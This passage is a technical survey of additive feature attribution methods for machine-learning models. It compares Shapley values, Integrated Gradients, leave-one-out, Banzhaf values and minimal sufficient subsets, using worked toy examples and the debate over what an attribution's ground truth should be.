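# What feature attributions are meant to measure: rival ground truths for additive explanations

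## Feature attributions and what would make one correct

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number that represents how much it contributed. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use attributions to justify decisions to the people affected, and developers use them to look for faults in a model. Methods that compute attributions are called explainers. Two of the best known are SHAP, which estimates a quantity from game theory called the Shapley value, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the original model near the input.

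Explainers often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six explainers on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Either many of those explanations were wrong, or "contribution" has several meanings and the explainers were measuring different things.

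### One loan applicant

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, trained a model on records from the online lender Lending Club to predict whether a borrower would default. The model used five features: credit score, address, income, number of recently opened accounts, and debt-to-income ratio. It gave one borrower a score of 0.28, which meant rejection under a cut-off that accepts 15% of applications. The rejection was puzzling because the borrower had a high income.

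The average score over all applicants was 0.14, so there was a gap of 0.14 to explain. Merrick and Taly's attribution put 0.10 of it down to recently opened accounts and 0.03 to address. The other three features got 0.00 to two decimal places, and rounding accounts for the missing hundredth. This is an additive attribution, meaning that its numbers satisfy

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

where x is the applicant's list of features, f(x) is the model's output, φ₀ is a reference value (here the average score) and φᵢ is the number for feature i.

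For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. Most models in current use are not linear. The effect of a new account may depend on how much debt the applicant already has, and then the equation above does little to determine the contributions, because any five numbers with the right total satisfy it.

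### Four choices that fix the target

An explainer's target is the quantity it is supposed to compute, as distinct from the number it returns. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a large family of explainers by how they remove features, which model behaviour they analyse, and how they summarise each feature's effect. It helps to treat the reference as a separate, fourth choice.

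A classifier's output can be read as a probability or as the raw score behind it, and attributions that add up on one scale generally do not add up on the other. Camburu's (2020) Oxford doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, defines additive attributions for classifiers on the probability of the predicted class, while Sarpong and Commey define them on the raw score.

Merrick and Taly explained the same rejection a second time, comparing the applicant only with applicants the model would accept. The reference value fell from 0.14 to 0.05. Credit score and income now received attributions of 0.02 each and the debt ratio 0.03, though all three had looked irrelevant in the first explanation. Recently opened accounts still had the largest attribution, 0.11. Merrick and Taly consider this comparison more apt for an applicant who wants to know why she was rejected, because it leaves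 out other rejected applicants.

**The value function.** Write S for a set of features and v(S) for the model's output when only the features in S count as known. A model does not come with such a function. It needs a value in every field, so somebody has to decide what goes into the empty ones, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, stress. Three rules are common:

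- The baseline value function fills the absent features from one fixed input b: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest).
- The interventional (or marginal) value function draws the absent features from the data without regard to the known ones, and averages the outputs: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- The conditional (or observational) value function averages the output over data that match the known features: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

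The last two always agree if the features are statistically independent, but researchers disagree about which to prefer when the features are dependent. With a single baseline, attributions can depend on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues give an example using a linear model in which one feature records gender, with a baseline of all zeros. Being male gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if the data code men as 1, even though the model makes identical predictions in both cases.

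With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets S, and so 2ⁿ values v(S). A sharing rule turns these values into one number per feature. The Shapley value is one such rule.

### The Shapley value, worked once

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 as a way to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Imagine the employees arriving one at a time, and note how much the profit rises as each walks in. An employee's Shapley value is that rise averaged over every possible order of arrival. With features in place of employees, the formula is

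φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the set S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

An invented loan model has two features, debt and new accounts. Its predicted risk of default is 0.10 when neither feature is known, 0.20 when only debt is known, 0.14 when only new accounts are known, and 0.40 when both are known. The features can become known in two orders, and each order has a weight of one half.

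| Order | Added by debt | Added by new accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| New accounts first | 0.40 − 0.14 = 0.26 | 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The two averages sum to 0.30, which is the full rise from 0.10 to 0.40. Debt alone raises the risk by 0.10, and new accounts alone raise it by 0.04. The remaining 0.16 is an interaction, an effect that appears only when both are present and that no sum of single-feature effects can reproduce. The Shapley value splits it equally between the two features.

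Other rules treat that 0.16 differently. Leave-one-out scores a feature by how much the output drops when only that feature is missing, which gives debt 0.26 and new accounts 0.20. Each score includes the whole interaction, so the two sum to 0.46, well over the 0.30 to be divided. Both rules start from the same four values of v, and neither contains an arithmetical mistake.

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it obeys four axioms:

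- Completeness: the attributions sum to the prediction minus the reference value.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same number.
- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

For any given v, the Shapley value is the only sharing rule that satisfies all four axioms. Leave-one-out fails the first. But the proof takes v as given, so it doesn't show whether v was a sensible choice. Chen and colleagues also warn against confusing axioms about v with axioms about the model. Under the conditional value function, a feature can change v(S) even if the model never uses it, so the dummy axiom can hold for v and fail for the model f. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) go further in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, where they regard such axioms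 as useful sanity checks that don't define what makes an explanation correct.

### Wrong numbers and different targets

Each extra feature doubles the number of sets, so exact computation is infeasible for most models and explainers use sampling instead. Sampling introduces error that is unrelated to what "contribution" means.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, show how much explanations can differ between runs. They describe a loan applicant, Alice, whom a credit model rejects with high confidence. In one run of the explainer, the leading features are the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In a second run on the same model and applicant, they are her savings, her checking account and her credit history. On Give Me Some Credit, a larger credit dataset, they explained each of a neural network's predictions five times,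 filling in absent features from a fresh random sample of 100 rows each time. Two runs had different leading features in 42.9% of comparisons. Runs disagreed far less on two smaller datasets, where the feature with the largest average attribution came first in 96% to 97% of runs.

In principle, more computation can remove errors like these. Merrick and Taly explained a forecast of bicycle rentals for one hour. With 100 reference rows, they got an attribution of −10 for the time of day, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1.

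The two explanations of the Lending Club rejection differ because they have different targets, so more sampling would not make them agree. Their confidence intervals were no wider than ±0.0007, but the attribution for the debt ratio was 0.00 in one and 0.03 in the other.

Stability across runs is therefore weak evidence that an explainer has computed the intended quantity. Hwang and colleagues tested a popular shortcut that replaces the background data with a few representative cluster centres. Repeated runs agreed much more closely, but for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from those computed with the full training data by more than the researchers' threshold in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for plain random sampling. The researchers do not call this bias, because a compressed background defines a different value function and hence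 a different target. Whether such a gap is an error depends on what the user meant to compute, which users seldom record.

### Truth about the model and truth about the world

Judging an explainer requires a ground truth, which is an attribution taken as correct. This attribution could describe either the model or the part of the world that the model's data came from.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, illustrate the difference with two users. A rejected loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model treated her, so a feature the model ignores is of no use to her, even if it predicts default very well. A biologist looking for genes that determine how a leukaemia responds to drugs wants to know about the disease rather than the particular model she trained, since several models might fit her data equally well.

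It is easy to mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the world. Suppose an explainer tells the applicant that a higher salary would have lowered her score. That may be true of the model, but as Haufe and colleagues point out, it does not follow that a higher salary would make her less likely to default. In their medical example, treating a symptom can change a model's diagnosis without affecting the disease. In their view, most of the purposes for which people want attributions, such as finding points of intervention or checking a model against expert knowledge, require facts about the world that a description of the model cannot supply.

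Camburu draws the same distinction, calling an explanation faithful if it describes how the model reached its prediction and correct if it gives good reasons for the answer. A faithful explanation of a bad model will contain bad reasons. Researchers commonly test faithfulness by deleting the features that an explainer ranks highest and measuring how far the model's performance drops. Such a test has its own rule for handling absent features, so it can favour explainers that use the same rule.

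### Two positions

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, where they argue that additive explainers have a common goal. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, produce explanations of the same additive form. They also proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties they consider desirable, and on that basis proposed them as the measure that all six methods approximate. This view is attractive because, if there is one target, explainers disagree only because some approximate it better than others, and engineers can work on improving the approximations.

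The proof takes as given a rule for representing absent features. Lundberg and Lee chose the conditional value function, but because it is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming that features are independent, which in effect yields the interventional one. *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, which they later wrote with others, argues that the choice between the two should depend on the application. Their later position therefore keeps the sharing rule fixed and lets the value function vary.

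Camburu reads Lundberg and Lee as arguing that every additive explainer should aim at Shapley values, and she disagrees. She contends that one prediction can have more than one true explanation in terms of its features, even when the model is simple enough to read line by line, and that the user should choose among them. She wants any paper that introduces an explainer to include a section specifying its intended behaviour, strengths and limitations. She also objects to studies that score explainers with different targets against a single ground truth. Haufe and colleagues likewise accept several notions of correctness, one for each use, but they want each stated as a formal problem before anybody designs a method. Otherwise, they argue, the algorithm defines what it measures. They criticise LIME on these grounds because its inventors never specified which features it should highlight.

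Researchers can test these positions on small models whose workings are fully known, provided they compute both attributions exactly and hold the output, reference and value function fixed. A case supports Lundberg and Lee if the rival numbers are misleading about something that can be checked in the model, for instance if they credit a feature that does nothing. It supports Camburu if both sets of numbers correctly answer questions a user might reasonably ask, and no further fact about the model would make either set false. Showing that the rival rule breaks an axiom is weaker evidence, because it persuades only those who already wanted attributions to obey that axiom. A disagreement that disappears with more sampling supports neither side. If two Shapley attributions differ because their value functions differ, "aim at Shapley values" is an incomplete instruction, though the sharing rule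 itself may still be the right one.

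## Sharing credit for a maximum: Shapley values and their rivals

The effect of a sharing rule is easier to see with everything else fixed. Suppose a model returns the largest of its three inputs, f(x) = max(x₁, x₂, x₃), and we want to explain its output at (5, 4, 0) against a baseline of all zeros. The value function v(S) is the largest value among the features in S. The output is 5 and the baseline output is 0, so there are 5 units to share.

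*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that, with a zero baseline, Shapley values, leave-one-out and an explainer called Integrated Gradients all give the same attributions for a linear model. For the maximum, they give three different answers.

### Three calculations

The Shapley value averages what each feature adds over all six orders of arrival. Since x₃ is zero, it adds nothing in any order, and only the relative order of x₁ and x₂ matters. In three of the orders x₁ comes before x₂, so x₁ adds 5 and x₂ adds nothing. In the other three x₂ comes first and adds 4, and x₁ then adds 1. The averages are 3 for x₁, 2 for x₂ and 0 for x₃.

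Leave-one-out removes one feature at a time from the full input. Removing x₁ lowers the output from 5 to 4, and removing either of the others leaves it at 5, so the scores are (1, 0, 0).

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients for neural networks. It does not switch features on one at a time. It moves all of them together along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x, and keeps track of how strongly the output responds to each feature on the way:

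IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when feature i alone changes. For the maximum, the points on the line are (5α, 4α, 0). The first feature is the largest at every point after the baseline, so the output rises as fast as x₁ and does not respond to small changes in the other two. The rates are therefore 1, 0 and 0, and multiplying them by the distances travelled, 5, 4 and 0, gives (5, 0, 0).

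All three sets of numbers describe the same function correctly, but each is easy to misread. The 0 from Integrated Gradients does not mean that x₂ is irrelevant, because the output is 4 when x₁ is missing. Nor does the Shapley value of 2 mean that lowering x₂ would lower the output. While x₁ stays at 5, the output is the same for any value of x₂ up to 5. No further fact about the function would show either answer to be false, so this case favours Camburu's view that one prediction can have several true explanations.

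### Three men and five dollars

Lundberg and Lee tried to settle the matter by asking participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide credit among three men in a story. The men earn money according to the best score any of them achieves in a quiz. The first answers 5 questions correctly, the second 4 and the third none, so the group earns $5. The most common answer among 52 people was $3, $2 and $0, which matches the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee report that people agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an explainer that compares a neural network's activations with those for a reference input.

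Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, take the study to report that every participant gave this answer, and they criticize it for omitting both the number of participants and the guidelines they received. But the published figure caption gives the number, 52, and describes this only as the most common answer, without giving how many chose it. The missing guidelines matter a good deal, because people dividing money among three men are likely to think about fairness, and Shapley devised his rule to divide gains fairly. If participants had been asked whose score determined the prize, many might have answered $5, $0 and $0.

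A second story concerned a sickness score, which is 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. Thirty people explained a score of 2. The Shapley value of each symptom is 1, because the first symptom added raises the score by 5 and the second lowers it by 3, and each symptom's contribution is averaged over both orders. But any additive attribution that treats the two symptoms alike also gives 1 to each. The story can therefore distinguish Shapley values only from rules that fail completeness or treat the symptoms differently.

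One reviewer for NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that the stories "have been chosen to favor SHAP" and described a case that might go the other way. Suppose part of an image classifier outputs zero unless the picture matches some pattern closely enough. Given random noise, it outputs zero, and a person might say that no pixel contributed anything. Shapley values could still be positive for pixels that happen to resemble the pattern and negative for the rest. The reviewer later recorded that the concerns had been addressed, but the example is still a reason not to generalise from two stories.

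### What the uniqueness theorem assumes

Lundberg and Lee ran the study to support their uniqueness theorem, which carries most of their argument. The three properties that, in their view, single out Shapley values are these:

- Local accuracy is their name for completeness.
- Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to get zero.
- Consistency compares two models. If a feature adds at least as much to every set of other features in the second model as in the first, its attribution must not be lower in the second.

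Lundberg and Lee rely on a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young. Young also required symmetry, but they say that in their setting it follows from the other conditions.

The three properties as stated do not single out the Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give a counterexample in which the features arrive in a fixed order and each is credited with what it adds. For the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the first two features add nothing and the third adds 1, so the attribution is (0, 0, 1), whereas Shapley gives a third to each. The attributions sum to the right total, and they satisfy consistency because each is one of the additions that the property compares. In the maximum example, a fixed order that starts with x₁ gives (5, 0, 0), so the three properties also allow the attribution that Integrated Gradients produces there.

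Van Batenburg (2025) repairs the theorem in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. He adds symmetry as a separate requirement and applies both symmetry and consistency only to features that are present in the input. He also corrects the printed formula, which in one of his examples produces attributions that sum to 1 when they should sum to 2. With these changes the theorem holds, so once v is fixed, the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies completeness, missingness, symmetry and consistency.

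Consistency also contains a hidden assumption that an attribution depends only on the values v(S). If two models have the same v(S) for every set S, then each feature adds at least as much in the first model as in the second, and vice versa, so consistency forces the two attributions to be equal. The model's behavior at any other input, including every input between the baseline and the one being explained, therefore cannot affect the attribution.

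For the maximum, the value function is the sum of two simpler ones, one worth 4 if either x₁ or x₂ is present and one worth 1 if x₁ is present. In the first, x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them 2 each. In the second, x₁ gets the whole 1. By linearity, the total attributions are (3, 2, 0). Integrated Gradients also has a symmetry property, but it applies to two features only if swapping them never changes the model's output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Here x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 4, so the property does not apply and Integrated Gradients need not split the 4 equally.

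### A second complete rule

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness. As the input moves along the line from b to x, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over all features of (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each feature's attribution is the integral of its term in that sum, so the attributions add up to the total change, f(x) − f(b). Integrated Gradients is also linear in the model, just as Shapley values are linear in the value function. SHAP is complete and linear too, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) uses these two properties to derive limits on what such explainers can reveal.

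The two rules can still give different attributions, even for a smooth model such as x₁²x₂. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the output is 1, and it is 0 if either feature is set to its baseline. Whichever feature is added second raises the output from 0 to 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of 1/2. Integrated Gradients uses the straight line from the baseline to the input, along which both features equal α as α goes from 0 to 1. The partial derivative with respect to x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 2α², which integrates to 2/3, and the partial derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁² = α², which integrates to 1/3.

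The product x₁x₂ has the same four values of v at the same input, so its Shapley values are again 1/2 and 1/2. Integrated Gradients also gives 1/2 and 1/2 for this model, but it gave 2/3 and 1/3 for the other model. This difference violates consistency, and it arises because Integrated Gradients uses information that v does not contain.

Whether this counts for or against the method depends on whether the user wants that information. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives the extreme example of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), where the output is 2¹⁰¹. Shapley credits each feature with half, which the paper calls "intuitively incorrect" given what is known about the function. Integrated Gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, so x₁ gets 100/101 of the total. This is the better summary for someone who wants to know how the output responds as the features grow together.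 But an equal split is right for someone who wants to know what happens when a feature is set to zero, because zeroing either one makes the whole output zero, whatever its exponent.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients differ more starkly on the minimum of two features. At (1, 3), min(x₁, x₂) is 1, and it drops to 0 if either feature returns to the baseline, so the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller feature, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that it is "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar verdict with the input (5, 1), though they mistakenly give its Shapley values as 2.5 and −1.5, when the correct values are again 1/2 each.

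Integrated Gradients has a practical weakness near ties. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) it is undefined, because the rates of change do not exist anywhere on the line, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point out in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. It gives all the credit to the first feature at (5, 4.99) and all of it to the second at (4.99, 5). The Shapley values are 2.505 and 2.495 in the first case and swap in the second. The jump in Integrated Gradients is accurate if the question is which feature is larger, but a user comparing two nearly identical applicants could easily mistake it for a large difference in how the model treated them.

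The rules are more closely related than these examples suggest. With two features, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle. Each order of arrival is a route along the edges, and the Shapley value averages over those routes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) describes it as a random walk along the edges of a many-dimensional box. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal instead. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the two are connected by dividing each feature into many small increments and computing Shapley values with every increment as a separate player. For a smooth model, each feature's total approaches its Integrated Gradients value as the increments shrink. Economists call this limit the Aumann–Shapley method. An instruction to use Shapley values therefore excludes Integrated Gradients only if it also requires each feature to arrive all at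 once.

Each rule also has a uniqueness theorem. Sundararajan and Najmi borrow both theorems from the economics of cost-sharing, which studies how to divide the cost of a joint project. Shapley values with a baseline and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry, and neither changes if a temperature is recorded in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Adding demand monotonicity singles out the Shapley value. This axiom requires that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not reduce its attribution. Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies the shared axioms plus proportionality, which requires attributions to be in proportion to the features' values when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. For example, the output of (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) is 216. Integrated Gradients divides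 it into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

Sundararajan and colleagues also offered a uniqueness proof for Integrated Gradients in 2017, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later researchers found counterexamples to it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn supply four replacements, each based on a different list of axioms. The original uniqueness claims for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were therefore both faulty, and both methods now have sound ones. These theorems don't establish which axioms a user should start from. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That describes the mathematics fairly, but there can still be better or worse reasons for preferring some axioms, and those reasons depend on what the attribution is for.

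### What is lost without completeness

Leave-one-out accounts for only 1 of the 5 units in the maximum example, and it can do worse. At (5, 5, 0), removing any one feature leaves the output at 5, because at least one of the first two features still equals 5. Every feature therefore scores zero, which would suggest to a user that none of them contributed to the output.

A less drastic way to give up completeness is the Banzhaf value, named after John Banzhaf, who used it in the 1960s to measure voting power. It averages the same additions as the Shapley value but gives every set of other features equal weight:

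βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. One can think of it as tossing a coin for each of the other features to decide whether it is present, and then asking how much feature i adds on average. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), there are four sets of other features. The feature adds 1 to the set containing both of the others and nothing to the remaining three, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4. The Shapley value is 1/3, because a feature arrives last in a third of all orders.

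| Model and input | Shapley | Integrated Gradients | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂, x₃) at (5, 4, 0) | 3, 2, 0 | 5, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 0 |
| x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | 1 each | 1/4 each |

Banzhaf and Shapley values coincide when only two features have an effect, which is why they agree in the first three rows. They differ more as more features interact. In a product of ten features, all equal to 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/10 but a Banzhaf value of 1/512, and the ten Banzhaf values sum to about 2% of the output. The ranking is unchanged, since all ten features are still tied, but the user can no longer read a Banzhaf value as a share of the prediction.

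For some uses that is a serious loss. Sundararajan and colleagues defend completeness with the example of a model that sets insurance premiums, where the score itself matters and a customer might reasonably want the whole amount explained. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that completeness gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign, which show how much the feature moved the output and in which direction. But completeness is a weak requirement on its own. Multiplying the leave-one-out scores for the maximum by 5 makes them complete and identical to Integrated Gradients.

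Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, think completeness is not essential, because multiplying every attribution by the same positive constant leaves the ranking unchanged, and people often use only the ranking. They group a feature's additions by the number of features already present. The Shapley value weights these groups equally, while leave-one-out uses only the group in which all other features are present. Kwon and Zou see no reason for equal weights if additions to small sets are more informative than additions to large ones, or the reverse. WeightedSHAP learns the weights from data.

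Kwon and Zou compare rankings by revealing the features one at a time, starting with the largest attribution, and measuring the gap between the actual prediction and the expected output given the features revealed so far. A ranking scores well if the gap shrinks quickly. By this measure, WeightedSHAP did better than Shapley values on several real datasets. Shapley values also did not produce the best ranking in simulations with 100 equally correlated features.

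Their simplest examples have two correlated features, and working through one shows how much the verdict depends on the test. Take the model 1.5x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. At (1, −2) the prediction is −0.5. Under the conditional value function, which Kwon and Zou use, the Shapley values are 2.7 and −3.2, so x₂ ranks first. Someone who knows only x₁ would expect an output of 2.1 and be off by 2.6, while someone who knows only x₂ would expect −3.8 and be off by 3.3. By this test, the Shapley values rank the wrong feature first. But someone who knows neither feature would expect 0 and be off by only 0.5, because the two features have large opposite effects that nearly cancel, as the Shapley values correctly show. The test measures how well a few features recover the prediction. That is a sensible aim, close to the one behind minimal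 sufficient subsets, but failing the test is not evidence that the credit has gone to the wrong feature.

### Linearity and symmetry

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, criticize the linearity axiom, which they call additivity. They cite a game theory textbook that describes it as mathematically convenient but less innocuous than the other axioms, since the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. Without this axiom, other rules are possible, such as giving nothing to features that have no effect and dividing the total equally among the rest.

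They concede that this rule would be useless for a linear model. For 10x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), it gives each feature 5.5. But they argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for some non-linear models. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every set except the full one has a value of zero, so all features get equal shares regardless of their values. At (100, 0.01), for instance, the product is 1 and each feature gets 1/2.

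The equal split matches the features' proportional effects, since raising either feature by 1% raises the product by 1%. Their absolute effects differ, because adding 1 to the second feature raises the output by 100, while adding 1 to the first raises it by 0.01. Kumar and colleagues have in mind a user who wants to know which changes to the data would move the prediction most, and they are right that the Shapley value does not provide this information. Integrated Gradients would not provide it in this example either, because with a zero baseline it also gives each feature an equal share.

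There are also good reasons to keep linearity. Models are often added together, as in a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the attributions for the forest should be the average of those for its trees. Rejecting linearity is also not enough to avoid the Shapley value, because Young's theorem shows, without assuming linearity, that it is the only attribution satisfying completeness, symmetry and consistency for a given v. The equal-split rule also fails consistency. If the model above becomes 20x₁ + x₂, the share of x₂ rises from 5.5 to 10.5 although x₂ adds exactly what it did before.

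*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) treats only completeness as essential and describes two large families of complete rules. The Weber set contains every rule that averages over the orders in which features can arrive, with any probabilities attached to those orders. The Shapley value gives all orders equal probability. The Harsanyi set contains rules that divide each group of features' dividend among its members, where the dividend is the group's value minus the dividends of all its smaller subsets. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally.

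For the maximum, x₁ alone has a dividend of 5 and x₂ alone has 4. Together they are worth 5, not 9, so the pair has a dividend of −4, and all other dividends are zero. The dispute is only over how to divide the −4 between x₁ and x₂. Dividing it equally gives (3, 2, 0), assigning all of it to x₂ gives (5, 0, 0), and assigning all of it to x₁ gives (1, 4, 0). All three attributions are complete. Il Idrissi and colleagues see such rules as different ways to summarise 2ⁿ values in n numbers. They consider the choice of value function more important, because no sharing rule can make up for a bad value function.

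The last of those answers suggests that completeness must be combined with other requirements. It gives x₂ four times as much credit as x₁, although x₁ is larger and x₂ adds nothing once x₁ is there. Symmetry is the usual protection against arbitrary rules, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a natural requirement. Without it, a method could give one factor of a product all the credit and the others none, based only on the order of the columns in a spreadsheet.

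The most serious challenge to symmetry is that there may be a reason to prefer one order. Frye and colleagues, as discussed by Kumar and colleagues, propose adding causes before their effects, so that a feature that fully determines another can take all the credit. Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the result then depends on how much the user already knows about the causes. The proposal also means that the attribution no longer describes only the function. The function max(x₁, x₂, x₃) does not specify whether one input causes another, so an attribution that favours x₁ on causal grounds partly reflects a belief about how the data arose.

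## Average contribution or sufficient set: a film-review model and Boolean classifiers

Every alternative to the Shapley value discussed so far has also been a list of numbers. Camburu and colleagues compare the Shapley value with a different kind of explanation, which lists only the features that are enough to produce the prediction. They use toy models that score reviews by a few simple rules, so how the models work is already known.

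The first model scores film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good". Failing that, it returns 0.7 for "nice", and failing that, 0.6 for "good". Any other review gets 0.

### Two explanations of one review

The model gives the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" a score of 0.9. Only "nice", "very" and "good" ever affect the score, so the Shapley values depend on the six orders in which these words can be added. "Very" adds nothing until "good" is present, and "nice" adds nothing once "very" and "good" are both present.

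| Order | Added by "good" | Added by "nice" | Added by "very" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, nice, very | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| good, very, nice | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| nice, good, very | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| nice, very, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| very, good, nice | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| very, nice, good | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.417 | 0.367 | 0.117 |

The averages sum to 0.9, as they should. (Camburu and colleagues print the last one as 0.116.)

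The rival explanation is a minimal sufficient subset, a set of features that yields the same prediction on its own and has no smaller part that does. For this review, that set is {"very", "good"}.

"Nice" has about three times the weight of "very" in one explanation and is missing from the other, yet both explanations follow from the model's rules. The model checks for "very good" first, finds it, and returns 0.9 without reaching the rule for "nice", so "very" and "good" are the words that produced this score. But if "good" were missing, the model would fall back on "nice" and return 0.7, while "very" would contribute nothing. "Nice" therefore matters more than "very" when each word's support for the score is averaged over shorter versions of the review. Both explanations are consistent with the code, which is why Camburu and colleagues call both ground truths.

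Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets each leave something out. A second review, "The movie was good, it was actually nice," scores 0.7. Its Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", and its minimal sufficient subset is {"nice"}. The Shapley values don't show whether the model needs both words. Another model could return 0.7 for both words together, 0.1 for "nice" alone and 0 for "good" alone. It would have the same Shapley values, even though "good" is redundant in the first model and necessary in the second. The minimal sufficient subset distinguishes the two models, but it doesn't show that the first would return 0.6 for "good" alone.

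The two explanations point to the same words for many reviews, such as those containing only one of the three phrases. Camburu and colleagues suspect that this agreement has helped to hide the difference between them.

### Words about taste in a score for smell

A second model scores beer reviews for smell only. It attaches each opinion word to the nearest aspect word, such as "taste" or "smell". "Peculiar" scores −0.3 and "horrible" scores −1. The review "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" therefore gets −0.3, and the minimal sufficient subset is {"peculiar", "smell"}, which matches how the model computed the score.

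The Shapley values are −0.29 for "smell", 0.26 for "tastes", −0.14 for "horrible" and −0.13 for "peculiar". "Tastes" has twice the weight of "peculiar", even though "peculiar" determined the smell score. This is because removing "tastes" leaves "horrible" without its aspect word, so the model applies "horrible" to "smell" and the score falls to −1. Restoring "tastes" raises the score again, and its Shapley value reflects that increase.

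Changing "horrible" to "amazing" leaves the smell score at −0.3, but the Shapley values change greatly. The published figures for this version do not follow from the stated rules. Applying the rules changes the value for "tastes" from 0.26 to −0.33. Its sign therefore changes because of an opinion that the model does not use for this prediction.

These numbers are correct for the value function, since the model does behave this way on the shortened reviews. They are misleading because deleting a word changes what the other words refer to. Sufficient subsets can mislead for the same reason. Suppose a model scores taste, and the review is "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." "Tastes" is sufficient together with either "amazing", because the second "amazing" describes the taste once the other words are deleted. Only the subset with the first "amazing" reflects how the model processes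 the full review. The Shapley values are the better guide here, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

### A cancellation that the sufficient subset hides

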